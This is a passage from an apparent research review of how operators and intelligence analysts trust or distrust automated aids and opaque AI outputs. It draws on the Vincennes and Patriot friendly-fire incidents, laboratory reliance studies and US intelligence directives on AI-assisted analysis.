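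The final report divided the blame less clearly than Time's headline on the leaked findings, *Blaming Men, Not Machines*, had suggested. Crowe defended Aegis but also wanted its engineers to redesign the displays so that a captain could find crucial information, such as whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, without looking from screen to screen.

#### Did Aegis identify the airliner?

Kahn and colleagues cite the incident as an example of harmful algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. The Navy's investigation supports only the narrower claim that Aegis correctly recorded the aircraft's movements and civilian code. The crew had to judge what type of aircraft it was. Crowe wrote that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft" it tracked.

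Even the correct data would not have proved that the aircraft was an airliner, because military aircraft can also send civilian codes, and US forces had seen Iranian ones do so and fly along airline routes. A steady climb was better evidence of an airliner, and Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. The crew therefore misread or overlooked good evidence, which is a different failure from rejecting a machine's advice. They also trusted one piece of equipment too readily when they attached the stray military code to the airliner.

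### The Patriot shootings, 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft. Unlike Aegis in 1988, it classified the objects it tracked. MIT Technology Review explains that the computers displayed their classifications to crews as icons on a screen. The first shooting took place in Kuwait at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, when a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them.

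The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). They sent an electronic challenge that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. When no reply came, they fired in self-defence, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator. They had followed their rules of engagement. The report's summary doesn't give a more detailed timeline of that minute, but it explains in some detail why the check failed.

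The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the battery's identification challenge, probably had a power fault that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could send the encrypted challenge but had not loaded the codes for the simpler one, which all coalition aircraft were using. Part of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The battery's crew therefore lacked the wider picture of air traffic that might have led them to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

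The British inquiry also found fault with the classification criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land could meet them. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

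Of the three cases, this is the clearest one in which hesitation would probably have saved lives. But the crew couldn't have known that, and a real anti-radiation missile might have destroyed their radar and killed them while they waited.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy as he flew his F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* (The Register, 2004). This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot bombed a Patriot radar in response (Fox News, *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*).

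The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined the three incidents together. It warned that investigators often had too little data to establish exact causes, and its full report is classified, so readers cannot reconstruct the F/A-18 shooting from the published summary. The Board did identify general weaknesses. The encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic", which suited heavy missile attacks, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

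In Iraq, by contrast, the board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one sortie in every 4,000 for a missile, a rate chosen only for illustration, it would have produced about ten false alarms, slightly more than the number of real missiles. A crew taught to trust every classification would have had no way to allow for the false alarms.

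*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports on an Army briefing that attributed part of the problem to training over the previous 12 years. Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles, and some of their skills in tracking aircraft had weakened. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training. More control would help only if crews also had a way to check the system's classifications, such as a working link to headquarters.

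### Checks, time and the value of waiting

No simple rule about trusting machines would have worked in every case. The Vincennes crew should have paid more attention to the data on their consoles, while the Patriot crews should have been more sceptical of their system's classifications. Petrov was right to reject his computer's conclusion, but an officer who rejected every alarm would eventually miss a real one.

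Opacity mattered most in the Patriot cases. An icon showed the crew the computer's conclusion, but not that it rested on a descending flight path and a missing transponder reply. If the screen had shown those reasons, the crew might have realised that a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would look the same. They would still have needed information about friendly flights to tell the difference. On the Vincennes, the altitude was already displayed, but an officer did not look at his screen, so an explanation from the computer could not have helped him.

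Petrov managed without an explanation because he had an independent reason to think the warning was false. His case is the closest to that of the analyst with the satellite image, who may know something about launchers or the surrounding roads that the software does not take into account. The comparison is imperfect because Petrov's superiors had other sensors, while the analyst may be the last person able to check.

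The value of waiting also varied. For the Patriot crew, another minute would probably have corrected the classification, but Rogers waited and received a false report. Both cases fit the earlier model, in which a delay is worthwhile only if it is likely enough to produce useful evidence, but they also show how hard it is to judge that likelihood from inside a control room.

None of these people was paralysed. Rogers came closest to visibly hesitating when he held fire at 20 miles, but he had a stated reason for waiting and then made a decision. The film *The Man Who Saved the World* shows Petrov hesitating until the last moment, but the PIR Center article treats most of the film as a loose adaptation of events. If Petrov rang after two minutes, he may simply have spent that time looking for confirmation.

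Their organisations had also pushed them towards acting. After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked another American ship, the USS *Stark*, in May 1987, commanders in the Gulf received revised rules stressing that they could respond before being shot at. Patriot crews had learned to engage early. An intelligence analyst may work under the opposite pressure, if asking for another image is the easiest choice to defend afterwards. The fact that air-defence crews were not paralysed is therefore weak evidence that analysts would not be.

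### The limits of famous incidents

Researchers know about these incidents because of how they ended, which makes them a poor basis for estimating rates. Podvig writes that Soviet false alarms happened all the time. In the month before the Vincennes incident, American ships in the Gulf region challenged aircraft 150 times, including 125 challenges to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. Fogarty's report describes a challenge on 8 June, in which a British Airways flight turned as the USS *Halyburton* directed and had a near miss with another civilian aircraft, but most of the 150 appear only in totals. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, but it is not known how many times a crew saw a false classification and held its fire. Without that number, nobody can work out how often operators followed bad advice.

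Paralysis is especially likely to go unrecorded. After an airliner is shot down, investigators collect data tapes and sworn testimony, but an analyst who spends too long checking may lose a target that her superiors never learn was there. Famous incidents would therefore tend to make mistaken action look more common than harmful delay, even if both were equally common. Laboratory tests with known numbers of false alarms avoid this problem, but they don't reproduce the danger and confusion of a real control room.

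Knowing the outcome also affects how people judge the decision. Petrov's doubts look wise because no missiles were coming. If he had been wrong, an inquiry would probably have asked why he contradicted the computer with no proof that it had failed. A fair judgment depends on what he knew at the time and how reliable the satellites were, and neither is well documented.

Early accounts can also be badly wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared Crowe's first public statements with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had described an aircraft diving outside its normal air corridor, but Fogarty found it was climbing inside the corridor. The crew also misremembered events. One supervisor recalled the airliner at 7,800 feet, but the tapes showed that it reached that height as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile struck. The tapes are incomplete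 too, because investigators could not recover what Rogers and his closest advisers had selected on their own displays.

These systems also used an older kind of automation. CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017) presents the military's long experience with automated systems as a source of lessons for more autonomous ones. That seems right for training, communications and display design, where the same problems could arise with any software. The comparison is weaker for investigating errors. The Tornado inquiry was able to examine Patriot's written classification criteria and conclude that they were too broad. A neural network that had learned to recognise missiles from examples might contain no such criteria, so investigators could be as unable as the crew to explain its mistake.

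## Laboratory tests of target-detection aids

From the late 1990s, psychologists ran laboratory tests of automated aids that searched photographs for soldiers, identified friendly troops or proposed targets. Because the researchers knew which images contained a soldier and how often the aid was wrong, they could count errors that would never reach an accident inquiry. The aids were much simpler than modern AI systems, but most of them also gave answers without reasons. The tests showed that people often stop trusting a good aid after seeing it make mistakes, especially false alarms. The tests are weaker evidence about paralysis because they mainly measured what participants chose and how quickly, not whether they could choose at all.

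### Use, misuse and disuse

*Humans and Automation* (1997), by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, defined the terms this research uses. "Use" is an operator's voluntary decision to turn automation on or off. "Misuse" is relying on it too much, and "disuse" is neglecting or underusing it. "Abuse" is when designers or managers automate a job without proper regard for the people who have to do it.

Misuse overlaps with automation bias, and disuse with algorithm aversion. The overlap is partial, because a person can also disuse an aid by never switching it on. Neither "misuse" nor "disuse" accurately describes an operator who keeps checking the aid's answer until the target is gone.

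In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave participants an X-ray screening task with advice from both an automated aid and what they believed was another person at the same time. Participants heavily underused both. Some apparent distrust of software may therefore be a preference for one's own first answer, the same difficulty Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin raised about their measure of algorithm aversion.

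### Soldiers hidden in photographs

The best-known tests of disuse took place at Cameron University in Oklahoma. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) describes three studies in which students there judged whether photographs of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated detector. The students considered the detector trustworthy and reliable when they had little experience of it. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err.

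Students learned from the short explanation that the detector responded to human-like shapes, which could appear in something harmless, such as the shading of a tree. They still could not tell whether a shadow had falsely triggered the detector in a given photograph. Even so, knowing why the aid might err increased their trust in it and their reliance on it, even when the extra trust was unwarranted.

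That result casts doubt on explanations as a remedy for opacity. Suppose the analyst's software had labelled a mobile crane as a launcher that morning. She might then dismiss its next label without considering it. If someone told her that the software can mislabel vehicles with long booms, she might keep using it, but the information would improve her judgement only if she could see whether the vehicle under the netting had a boom. Otherwise, she would be more willing to follow the software but no better at telling when it was wrong.

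A few errors may do so much harm partly because people expect machines to be nearly perfect. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), a theoretical paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, divides this "perfect automation schema" into high expectations of machines and a belief that a machine should be abandoned once it errs. A person who holds both beliefs could give up on an aid that is right 95 times in 100. But the paper proposes that such general beliefs matter less as people learn about a particular system. If so, an hour-long laboratory test may exaggerate how long the disappointment would last in daily users of the same software.

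In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) propose that operators decide whether to rely on an aid partly by comparing how reliable they think it is with how reliable they think they are. Operators can misjudge either. An operator who notices the aid's mistakes and overlooks her own will underuse an aid that is better than she is, even if she has judged the aid fairly.

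*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) examined how trust changes after each individual error. In the study, 75 people memorised a series of images and then tried to recognise them in 40 trials. In each trial they gave an answer, received a recommendation from an automated aid, gave a final answer and rated their trust. An error by the aid reduced trust more when the final answer was wrong. It also reduced trust slightly more when the person's first answer had been right, although that difference was marginal. A false label could therefore reduce an analyst's trust in her software much more if it led to a bad report than if she caught it in time.

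These are ratings, and people do not always act on them. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2026) found that aviators' stated trust did not predict how they used automation, in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*. The Cameron University studies are more informative here than studies of trust alone, because they also recorded reliance.

### A rifle device that could identify only friends

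Infantry soldiers have much less time than an analyst to identify what they see. Engineers tried to help them with a rifle-mounted device that sends a laser signal and a transponder on the helmets of friendly troops that answers it. Soldiers find it hard to handle the system's asymmetry, in which a reply means a friend but no reply could mean an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder has failed. The Patriot crew in Kuwait faced the same ambiguity when the Tornado did not answer.

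Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, working with the Canadian defence research agency, tested how people use a simulated version of this device. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises their experiments and others from the same project. The researchers wanted to know whether people relied on the device as much as they should. Earlier studies had not clearly defined the right level of reliance, so the researchers used a method from signal detection theory that separately measures how well a person can tell enemies from friends (sensitivity) and how readily the person fires (response bias).

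An invented example shows how the method works. Suppose a soldier meets 100 figures, of whom 50 are enemies and 50 are friends, and every friend's transponder should reply. He should fire at a figure that does not reply if what he sees is sufficiently more likely to come from an enemy than from a friend. The threshold for that ratio is

$$\beta^{*} = \frac{\text{friends who do not reply}}{\text{enemies}} \times \frac{\text{harm of shooting a friend}}{\text{harm of sparing an enemy}}$$

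| Transponders | Friends among the figures that do not reply | Threshold if both mistakes are equally bad | Threshold if shooting a friend is four times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| No device | 50 of 100 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Half fail | 25 of 75 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| One in five fails | 10 of 60 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The more reliable the transponders are, the less visual evidence a soldier needs before firing at a figure that has not replied. If one transponder in five fails, and shooting a friend is as bad as sparing an enemy, he should hold his fire only when what he sees is more than five times as likely to come from a friend as from an enemy.

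Researchers can estimate the threshold that a person actually uses from two rates: the share of enemies he engages (the hit rate, *H*) and the share of friends he engages (the false-alarm rate, *F*). On the usual assumption that the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width,

$$\beta = \exp\left(\frac{z(F)^2 - z(H)^2}{2}\right)$$

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A soldier who fires at 90 per cent of the enemies who do not reply and 20 per cent of the friends has a threshold of about 0.63. That is close to the best value of 0.5 if half of the transponders fail. If only one in five fails, he is demanding far too much evidence, and so he is under-relying on the device. His accuracy alone would not reveal this, since a soldier with poor eyesight could have the same error rate for a different reason.

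In the first Toronto experiment, participants struggled to estimate the device's reliability. Those who believed it was more reliable trusted it more, and those who trusted it more relied on it more, but the direct link between belief and reliance was weak. When the researchers told participants the true reliability, their trust and reliance became appropriate. This is the most useful result in the section for someone with an opaque system, because participants only needed to know how often the device failed, not why.

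A second experiment changed how participants activated the device and how it displayed its answer, to make the simulation more like real prototypes. These changes affected trust but generally not reliance. A third experiment tested ways of displaying the device's reliability. Participants were better at telling friends from enemies when the display used a graphic that degraded as reliability fell, and they relied on the device more appropriately when its answer and its reliability appeared together rather than separately. Showing a reliability figure next to the answer may therefore help users more than printing it in a manual.

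The Canadian researchers later tested an automatic target detector. Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* reports that they told participants beforehand how reliable the detector was, usually between 50 and 100 per cent, and how likely it was to pick out a soldier rather than a civilian. Hollands said that participants who knew about the detector's bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it, and that detection was much better with the detector than without it, whatever the bias. The first result may be a problem, because someone who knows that a detector marks too many people as soldiers should become more sceptical of its alarms, not share its bias.

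#### Evidence that builds up over time

The same Canadian project produced a model that suggests how a doubtful aid could slow a decision. In Bryant's account, a soldier's readiness to call someone hostile rises and falls as he takes in new information, and he acts once it passes a threshold. Seeing a man in uniform carrying a rifle might raise his readiness, and recognising the uniform of the Afghan police would then lower it. If he then comes under fire, his readiness may pass the threshold. The effect of each piece of information depends partly on how certain he thinks it is.

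An aid's answer would be one more piece of information. If the soldier trusts the aid, its answer could take him most of the way to the threshold for a decision at once. If he does not, he will need more evidence from elsewhere and will probably take longer, and if no other evidence is coming, he may never decide. Distrust could therefore cause paralysis even without regret or fear of blame.

The project tested only part of the model. Twenty-eight Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village, where each met 48 figures. They identified enemies more accurately and confidently when the signs were strong. When the instructions warned of a general threat, they were marginally more likely to mistake friends or civilians for enemies. But the reservists had no target-detection aid, and the project measured their accuracy, confidence, use of force and which signs they noticed, not delay, so the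 prediction about delay remains a deduction from the model.

### Alarms and silence

A target-detection aid can err by sounding an alarm when there is no target or by staying silent when there is one. Joachim Meyer, an engineering psychologist, called acting on an alarm "compliance" and holding back when there is no alarm "reliance". His sense of "reliance" is narrower than the one in "calibrated reliance", which covers both responses.

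Suppose software examines 100 images and marks 40 as containing a target. If the analyst reports a target in 24 of the marked images, her compliance is 60 per cent. If she reports no target in 57 of the other 60, her reliance is 95 per cent. Her overall agreement with the software is 81 per cent, but that figure alone does not show that she rejects two in five of its alarms.

Two aids can make the same number of errors but need to be used quite differently. In a set of 200 photographs, half of which show a soldier, an aid that gives 20 false alarms and misses no soldiers is right 90 per cent of the time, as is one that misses 20 soldiers and gives no false alarms.

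| Aid | Alarms that are true | Silences that are correct | What a well-informed user would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 false alarms, no misses | 100 of 120 (83%) | 80 of 80 (100%) | Check alarms if there is time, and trust silence |
| No false alarms, 20 misses | 80 of 80 (100%) | 100 of 120 (83%) | Act on alarms at once, and check when the aid is silent |

In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had 32 undergraduates do a tracking task while monitoring a simulated system with the help of an automated aid. An aid prone to false alarms hurt their overall performance more than one prone to misses. It reduced both compliance (how readily people act on alarms) and reliance (how far they trust the aid's silence), whereas an aid prone to misses appeared to affect only reliance. On the reasoning above, false alarms should have reduced only compliance.

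False alarms are more visible than misses, which may explain part of the difference. An operator who responds to an alarm and finds nothing knows that the aid was wrong, but she may never notice a soldier that both she and the aid missed. Each false alarm also interrupts other work. After enough of them, she has reason to hesitate, either to check the alarm or to finish what she is doing, and eventually she may stop responding at all (disuse).

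*Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation* (2009) took up the same question with a task closer to that of a drone operator. Participants received an aid's recommendation before each image and then judged whether the image contained an enemy target. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and the kind of error it made. They compared four theories and concluded that only one with several processes of trust, rather than a single level of trust that falls after every mistake, could explain the results.

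The false-alarm effect also depends on the consequences of mistakes. Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton's *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* reports an experiment involving the US Naval Research Laboratory in which participants seemed to pay attention only to how often the aid sounded an alarm. The paper attributes this to a simple reward system with no explicit penalty for trusting the aid. People who lose nothing by following a false alarm have little reason to learn which alarms are false. In a targeting cell, following a false alarm could kill someone, so the size of the effect in students playing for points is a poor guide to its size there.

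The analyst's main difficulty is that launchers are rare, so most alarms may be false even from a good detector, as they were for the convoy. She would then learn from experience to respond slowly, which would be right if she could check an alarm quickly and well. The same habit would harm her on a day when launchers were common and most alarms were true.

### Deciding against a clock

The aids in the detection experiments identified what was there. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman studied aids that also advised people what to do. Eighteen participants had limited time to match enemy units with friendly units that could attack them. They sometimes worked unaided and sometimes had either "information automation", which organised the relevant data, or one of three forms of "decision automation",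 which ranked or recommended the possible attacks. The automation was right either 80 or 60 per cent of the time.

When the automation was right, people decided significantly faster than they did unaided. This is some evidence that recommendations don't always slow people down, but the task was routine matching and no lives depended on the result.

When the automation was 80 per cent reliable, wrong advice reduced accuracy more if it came as a recommendation than as organised information. When the automation was 60 per cent reliable, both kinds of wrong advice reduced accuracy. The usual explanation for the first result is that people stop examining the underlying data when a mostly reliable system gives them a recommendation. Rovira and her colleagues concluded that designers who cannot guarantee reliable recommendations should let users inspect the raw data.

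Later evidence broadly supports these findings. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, found that more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when it failed. The harm was most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to selecting an action. A system that nominates targets is on the more dangerous side of that line. One that labels a vehicle in an image is near the line but on the analysis side, since the label does not tell the commander what to do.

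In *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration*, Fan, Oh and colleagues (2008) tested 60 simulated command-and-control teams, each with one human operator and two software agents. The operators had to detect and respond to battlefield threats using agent recommendations that were sometimes systematically wrong. Experienced operators accepted fewer inappropriate recommendations than inexperienced ones. Knowing how reliable the agents were also affected the teams' performance and how operators corrected bad recommendations. The benefit of disclosing reliability therefore extends beyond the Toronto rifle task.

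An experiment with the same time limit in every condition cannot show the effect of time pressure. In *Automation Reliance Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice and Keller compared hurried people with unhurried ones and found that people depended more on a diagnostic aid when they had less time. Ranes and colleagues found a similar effect for workload, which is related to time pressure but not the same. Aviators complied more with automation when their workload was higher.

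Relying more on an aid under time pressure can be sensible. Suppose a person searching an image is right 90 per cent of the time when she has a minute to look but only 70 per cent of the time when she has two seconds, and the aid is right 85 per cent of the time. Copying the aid would make her more accurate when she has two seconds but less accurate when she has a minute. If the aid were right only 65 per cent of the time, copying it would make her less accurate even when she was rushed, and she would not have the time she needed to find out that the aid was bad.

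Pressure could also lead people to ignore an aid. An operator who has another urgent task and expects most alarms to be false gains little by stopping to check them. She also gains little from the aid if reading its display takes longer than looking at the target. Neither response is paralysis, and both would shorten the decision. In these laboratory tasks, a deadline seems mainly to change which source people follow, perhaps because the tasks gave them a default answer and little reason to fear giving it.

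### AI advisers in a timed naval game

Most recent experiments with AI advisers still leave these older questions open, but some test a series of decisions whose results appear only later, which the earlier tests did not. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, put 26 video-game players in command of a small naval force. Each player had five aircraft to divide between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence and another recommended how many for attack. The player then had 30 seconds to decide while the battle continued.

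The advisers were neural networks that had learned by playing the game in simulation, and they gave numbers without reasons. Half of the players also saw a confidence score, which showed how strongly the network favoured its chosen action but not what in the battle had led to the recommendation.

The advice was also flawed. The defensive adviser tended to send several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived, whereas players who waited and sent aircraft gradually scored higher. After a bad game, many players kept the flawed defence and instead delayed their attacks, which had less effect on the score. Among players who kept the same defence, those who had attacked early changed their timing significantly more often after a bad game than those who had attacked late (p = 0.027).

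Heavy losses also made players more cautious. Compared with players who had just won clearly, those who had just lost clearly moved towards strategies that kept more aircraft back or sent them to defend sooner (p = 0.043). The difference disappeared when Parakh and Feigh included narrow wins and losses.

This harm differs in kind from those in the earlier experiments. When a soldier detector marks an empty photograph, feedback can show at once that it was wrong. In the naval game, a player learned only that several minutes of decisions by one person and two machines had ended badly. Without reasons from either adviser, the player had little basis for deciding which to overrule next time. Intelligence analysts may have even less basis for such decisions, because some never learn whether a report was right.

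The experiment is small, and its design makes it uncertain why players changed strategy. Each player contributed several games, which are not independent. An easier game always followed a hard one, and the quality of the AI changed with the difficulty. Players could see the enemy's aircraft, so they may sometimes have changed strategy in response to the new game rather than the previous result. Parakh and Feigh also pooled the players who saw confidence scores with those who did not, so their analysis does not show whether the scores helped.

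Researchers have tried feedback as well as explanations on newer systems. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) found that feedback meant to correct people's trust did not make their use of automated advice more accurate, although greater transparency had benefits. The results may differ from those of the Toronto experiments because of what people learned. A soldier who knows that one transponder in five fails can work out how much weight to give a missing reply, while someone who is told that she trusts a system too much still has to discover which of its answers to doubt.

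Parakh and Feigh recorded how long each player took to decide, but their analysis uses only the players' choices and scores. The decision times could show whether players slowed down after a loss, and the 30-second limit would roughly indicate when slowing down became harmful. Slow decisions would be evidence of paralysis only if the extra time did more harm than good.

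## Intelligence analysts working with AI outputs

Players in the naval game only had to decide how many aircraft to use, but intelligence analysts also have to justify their conclusions in writing. This is harder when part of a conclusion comes from software that gives no reasons. Little research has been done on analysts in this position. A British experiment timed ten of them. Those who could not see how their software searched for information had more long pauses, but all ten reached a conclusion. Most other evidence is about trust, accuracy or what people say they want from AI.

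### Describing a source that gives no reasons

Analysts at US intelligence agencies work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. According to the official web page *IC Analytic Standards*, the standards date from 2007, and the director approved them again in June 2023.

The directive requires analysis to be objective, politically independent, timely and based on all available sources. Analysts must also describe the quality of their sources and methods, explain how uncertain their judgements are, separate information from assumptions, and consider other explanations. The analyst with the satellite image could partly meet each of the last four requirements without knowing why the software labelled the vehicle a launcher.

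| What she has to cover | What she can write | What she cannot write without the software's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the source | The age of the image and the software's test results | Which features of the vehicle led to the label |
| Uncertainty | How often similar labels have been right | Whether something in this image misled the software |
| Other explanations | Why she thinks it could be a fuel truck | Why the software preferred "launcher" |
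| Information and assumptions | That the label is an unconfirmed automated classification | Whether the software used facts that she is also using |

The last gap could lead her to make a mistake she cannot notice. Suppose the label, properly weighed, puts the chance of a launcher at 50 per cent. She knows that the junction is near a launch site, judges that this doubles the odds, and raises her estimate to 67 per cent. If the software already accounted for the location, she has counted it twice, and her estimate should have stayed at 50 per cent. In the directive's fixed vocabulary, she would write "likely" when she should write "roughly even chance". Hughes and colleagues warn that a model's output may combine sources of varying reliability, and that one model's output may feed another. Both would make double counting harder to trace.

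She cannot choose a term from the software's score of 0.87 either. A probability of 87 per cent would be "very likely", but the score may not be a true probability on this road. In the earlier example of a launcher detector, about 15 per cent of alarms were true where launchers were rare, and about 95 per cent where they made up half the vehicles. Based on an alarm alone, she should write "very unlikely" in the first case and "very likely" in the second.

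The analyst also cannot copy the AI's score into her report as her level of confidence, because under the directive that level depends on the evidence and logic behind a judgement. A research brief from the National Intelligence University reports that the directive's 2007 version was hard to apply because it did not define confidence levels and agencies used the term inconsistently. A reader who saw "high confidence" might not know that it came from an AI score.

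She can still write an acceptable report. The directive requires her to describe a method and its weaknesses, but not to explain every step inside it. She could say that the vehicle is likely a launcher, that this judgement rests mainly on an automated label from one image, and that a fuel truck could look similar under netting. Analysts already have to describe human sources whose motives they may not fully understand.

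The directive also discourages paralysis. Analysis has to reach its users in time for them to act, and analysts "should not avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". They can adapt the standards to the time available, so a six-minute identification does not need the sourcing of a long assessment. But agencies monitor compliance by evaluating their analytic reports, which would reveal poor sourcing but not a report an analyst never sent because she was still checking.

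### Who answers for an AI-assisted finding

In January 2025, the Director of National Intelligence signed Intelligence Community Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (ODNI, 2025). It keeps staff "responsible and accountable" for analysis and decisions that draw on AI, and gives them the right to challenge and reject AI recommendations when appropriate. Agencies must tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. Agencies must also test their AI systems for unexpected changes in performance.

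Directive 505 requires agencies to keep data traceable from a system's inputs to its outputs as far as practicable. Where relevant, they must also design AI systems so that analysts can follow Directive 203 and a companion directive on citing sources. With traceable data, the analyst could find the image behind a label and see how old it was. She might still not know why the software chose "launcher", and Directive 505 does not require an explanation for each output. She could therefore have the authority to reject the label, and be accountable for doing so, without enough information to judge whether she should.

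In June 2026, President Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to adopt AI faster, Edwards (2026) reported in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*. The memorandum replaced National Security Memorandum 25, which was the basis for Directive 505's rules for managing risk. ODNI still listed Directive 505 in July 2026, but the future of those rules is uncertain. ODNI was also preparing a policy framework to speed up adoption, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026).

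Federal News Network reported that a standard ODNI signed in December 2024 covers how analysts cite open-source and commercial information, including services that use AI. Such rules can help a reader trace a claim, but someone still has to do that work. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* describes analysts who may receive machine-generated correlations in seconds, then wait hours or days for interagency coordination, source validation, or approval.

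A report may be late because the analyst is undecided or because she has decided and is waiting for a signature. A study that measured only the time between an AI output and the published report could not distinguish indecision from procedural delay, so researchers have to watch analysts while they work.

### Long pauses in a ten-analyst exercise

Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong (2023), in *The Impact of System Transparency on Analytical Reasoning*, observed ten analysts from the British police, the National Crime Agency, the armed forces and the prison service. Each had spent at least three years in jobs that involved network analysis, which maps links between people, phones and organisations. In a scenario based on a real investigation, the analysts had to work out who probably owned a phone involved in the sale of an illegal gun.

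The ten analysts asked questions of Pan, a system that turns a question in ordinary language into a series of searches. All of them saw a graph of the people, phones and organisations that Pan found. Five could also read descriptions of each search's purpose and limits. The other five could see the results but not the rules behind them, so Pan was only partly opaque to them.

Pan's limits were easy to misunderstand. A question about what was "associated" with a person returned only direct links, while a question about "connections" returned the shortest chain between two points, and only if it had no more than three links. One analyst assumed that if Pan found no path, none existed. After reading in the description that Pan looked only three links away, the analyst planned later questions around that limit. Another analyst, who did not have the descriptions, overlooked further connections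 between the likely owner of the phone and a known criminal, and dismissed another person as a red herring.

Hepenstal and colleagues counted any gap of more than three minutes between questions as a "meaningful delay". Analysts without the descriptions had significantly more of these delays per ten minutes of work (p = 0.009). They also took longer to settle on a hypothesis, although the two groups asked a similar number of questions. After the first six minutes, only the group without descriptions had long gaps. Their remarks during those gaps showed that they were confused about how Pan had found its information and wanted to pursue inquiries that it could not handle.

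This is direct evidence that hiding how a system works can make analysts hesitate. Some of the extra time was probably wasted, because analysts were guessing at rules they could not look up. One analyst discounted a key suspect after misunderstanding a search, so taking longer did not reliably correct such mistakes.

The slower group's pace is not evidence of paralysis. All ten analysts reached a plausible hypothesis that the data supported. Delay did not harm the imaginary investigation, so nobody can tell when further thought stopped being worthwhile. The scenario also lacked enough evidence to prove who owned the phone, so it is hard to tell whether the faster group was also more accurate.

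The experiment was also very small. More than 90 per cent of the questions (132) came within three minutes of the previous one, so at most 14 gaps were longer. With five people in each group, one or two slow analysts could account for much of the difference. Hepenstal and colleagues also ran five one-sided tests. If they had corrected for this by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by five, the result for delays would still have been statistically significant, but only just.

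The sessions took place online because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Analysts watched a shared screen and told a researcher what to enter. The same researcher ran every session, introduced the extra descriptions to the analysts who received them, and asked analysts about their thinking as they worked. The gaps therefore included conversation with a researcher who knew each analyst's group. The paper does not report whether the researchers assigned analysts to the groups at random.

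Analysts who used Pan every day might learn its limits and stop hesitating, or they might become confident in a mistaken idea of how it worked. Each session lasted an hour at most, too short to show which outcome was more likely.

The result is also hard to apply to image recognition. Pan's designers could describe its searches because people had written the rules, but a neural network that has learned to recognise launchers may have no such rules. The nearest equivalent for the analyst with the satellite image might be a note saying that nobody had tested the software on vehicles under netting. The note would save her from guessing whether the software could handle such vehicles, though it would not explain why the software had chosen "launcher".

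### Lost trust in software and in colleagues

A short exercise reveals little about why people keep or abandon a tool over months of real work. Dorton and Harper, in *Trustable AI*, asked people with naval intelligence experience to recall events that made them gain or lose trust in an AI system. They collected nine stories, four about gaining trust and five about losing it, and noted which of about a dozen possible causes appeared in each.

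Eight of the nine stories mentioned whether people could understand the system, including all five about losing trust. Six mentioned its usefulness, and three of the five stories about losing trust mentioned errors or false alarms. In one story, a ship's captain could not tell whether it was safe to override a navigation recommendation without understanding how the software had produced it. Paralysis might occur in a similar situation, but Dorton and Harper do not say what the captain did or how long he or she took.

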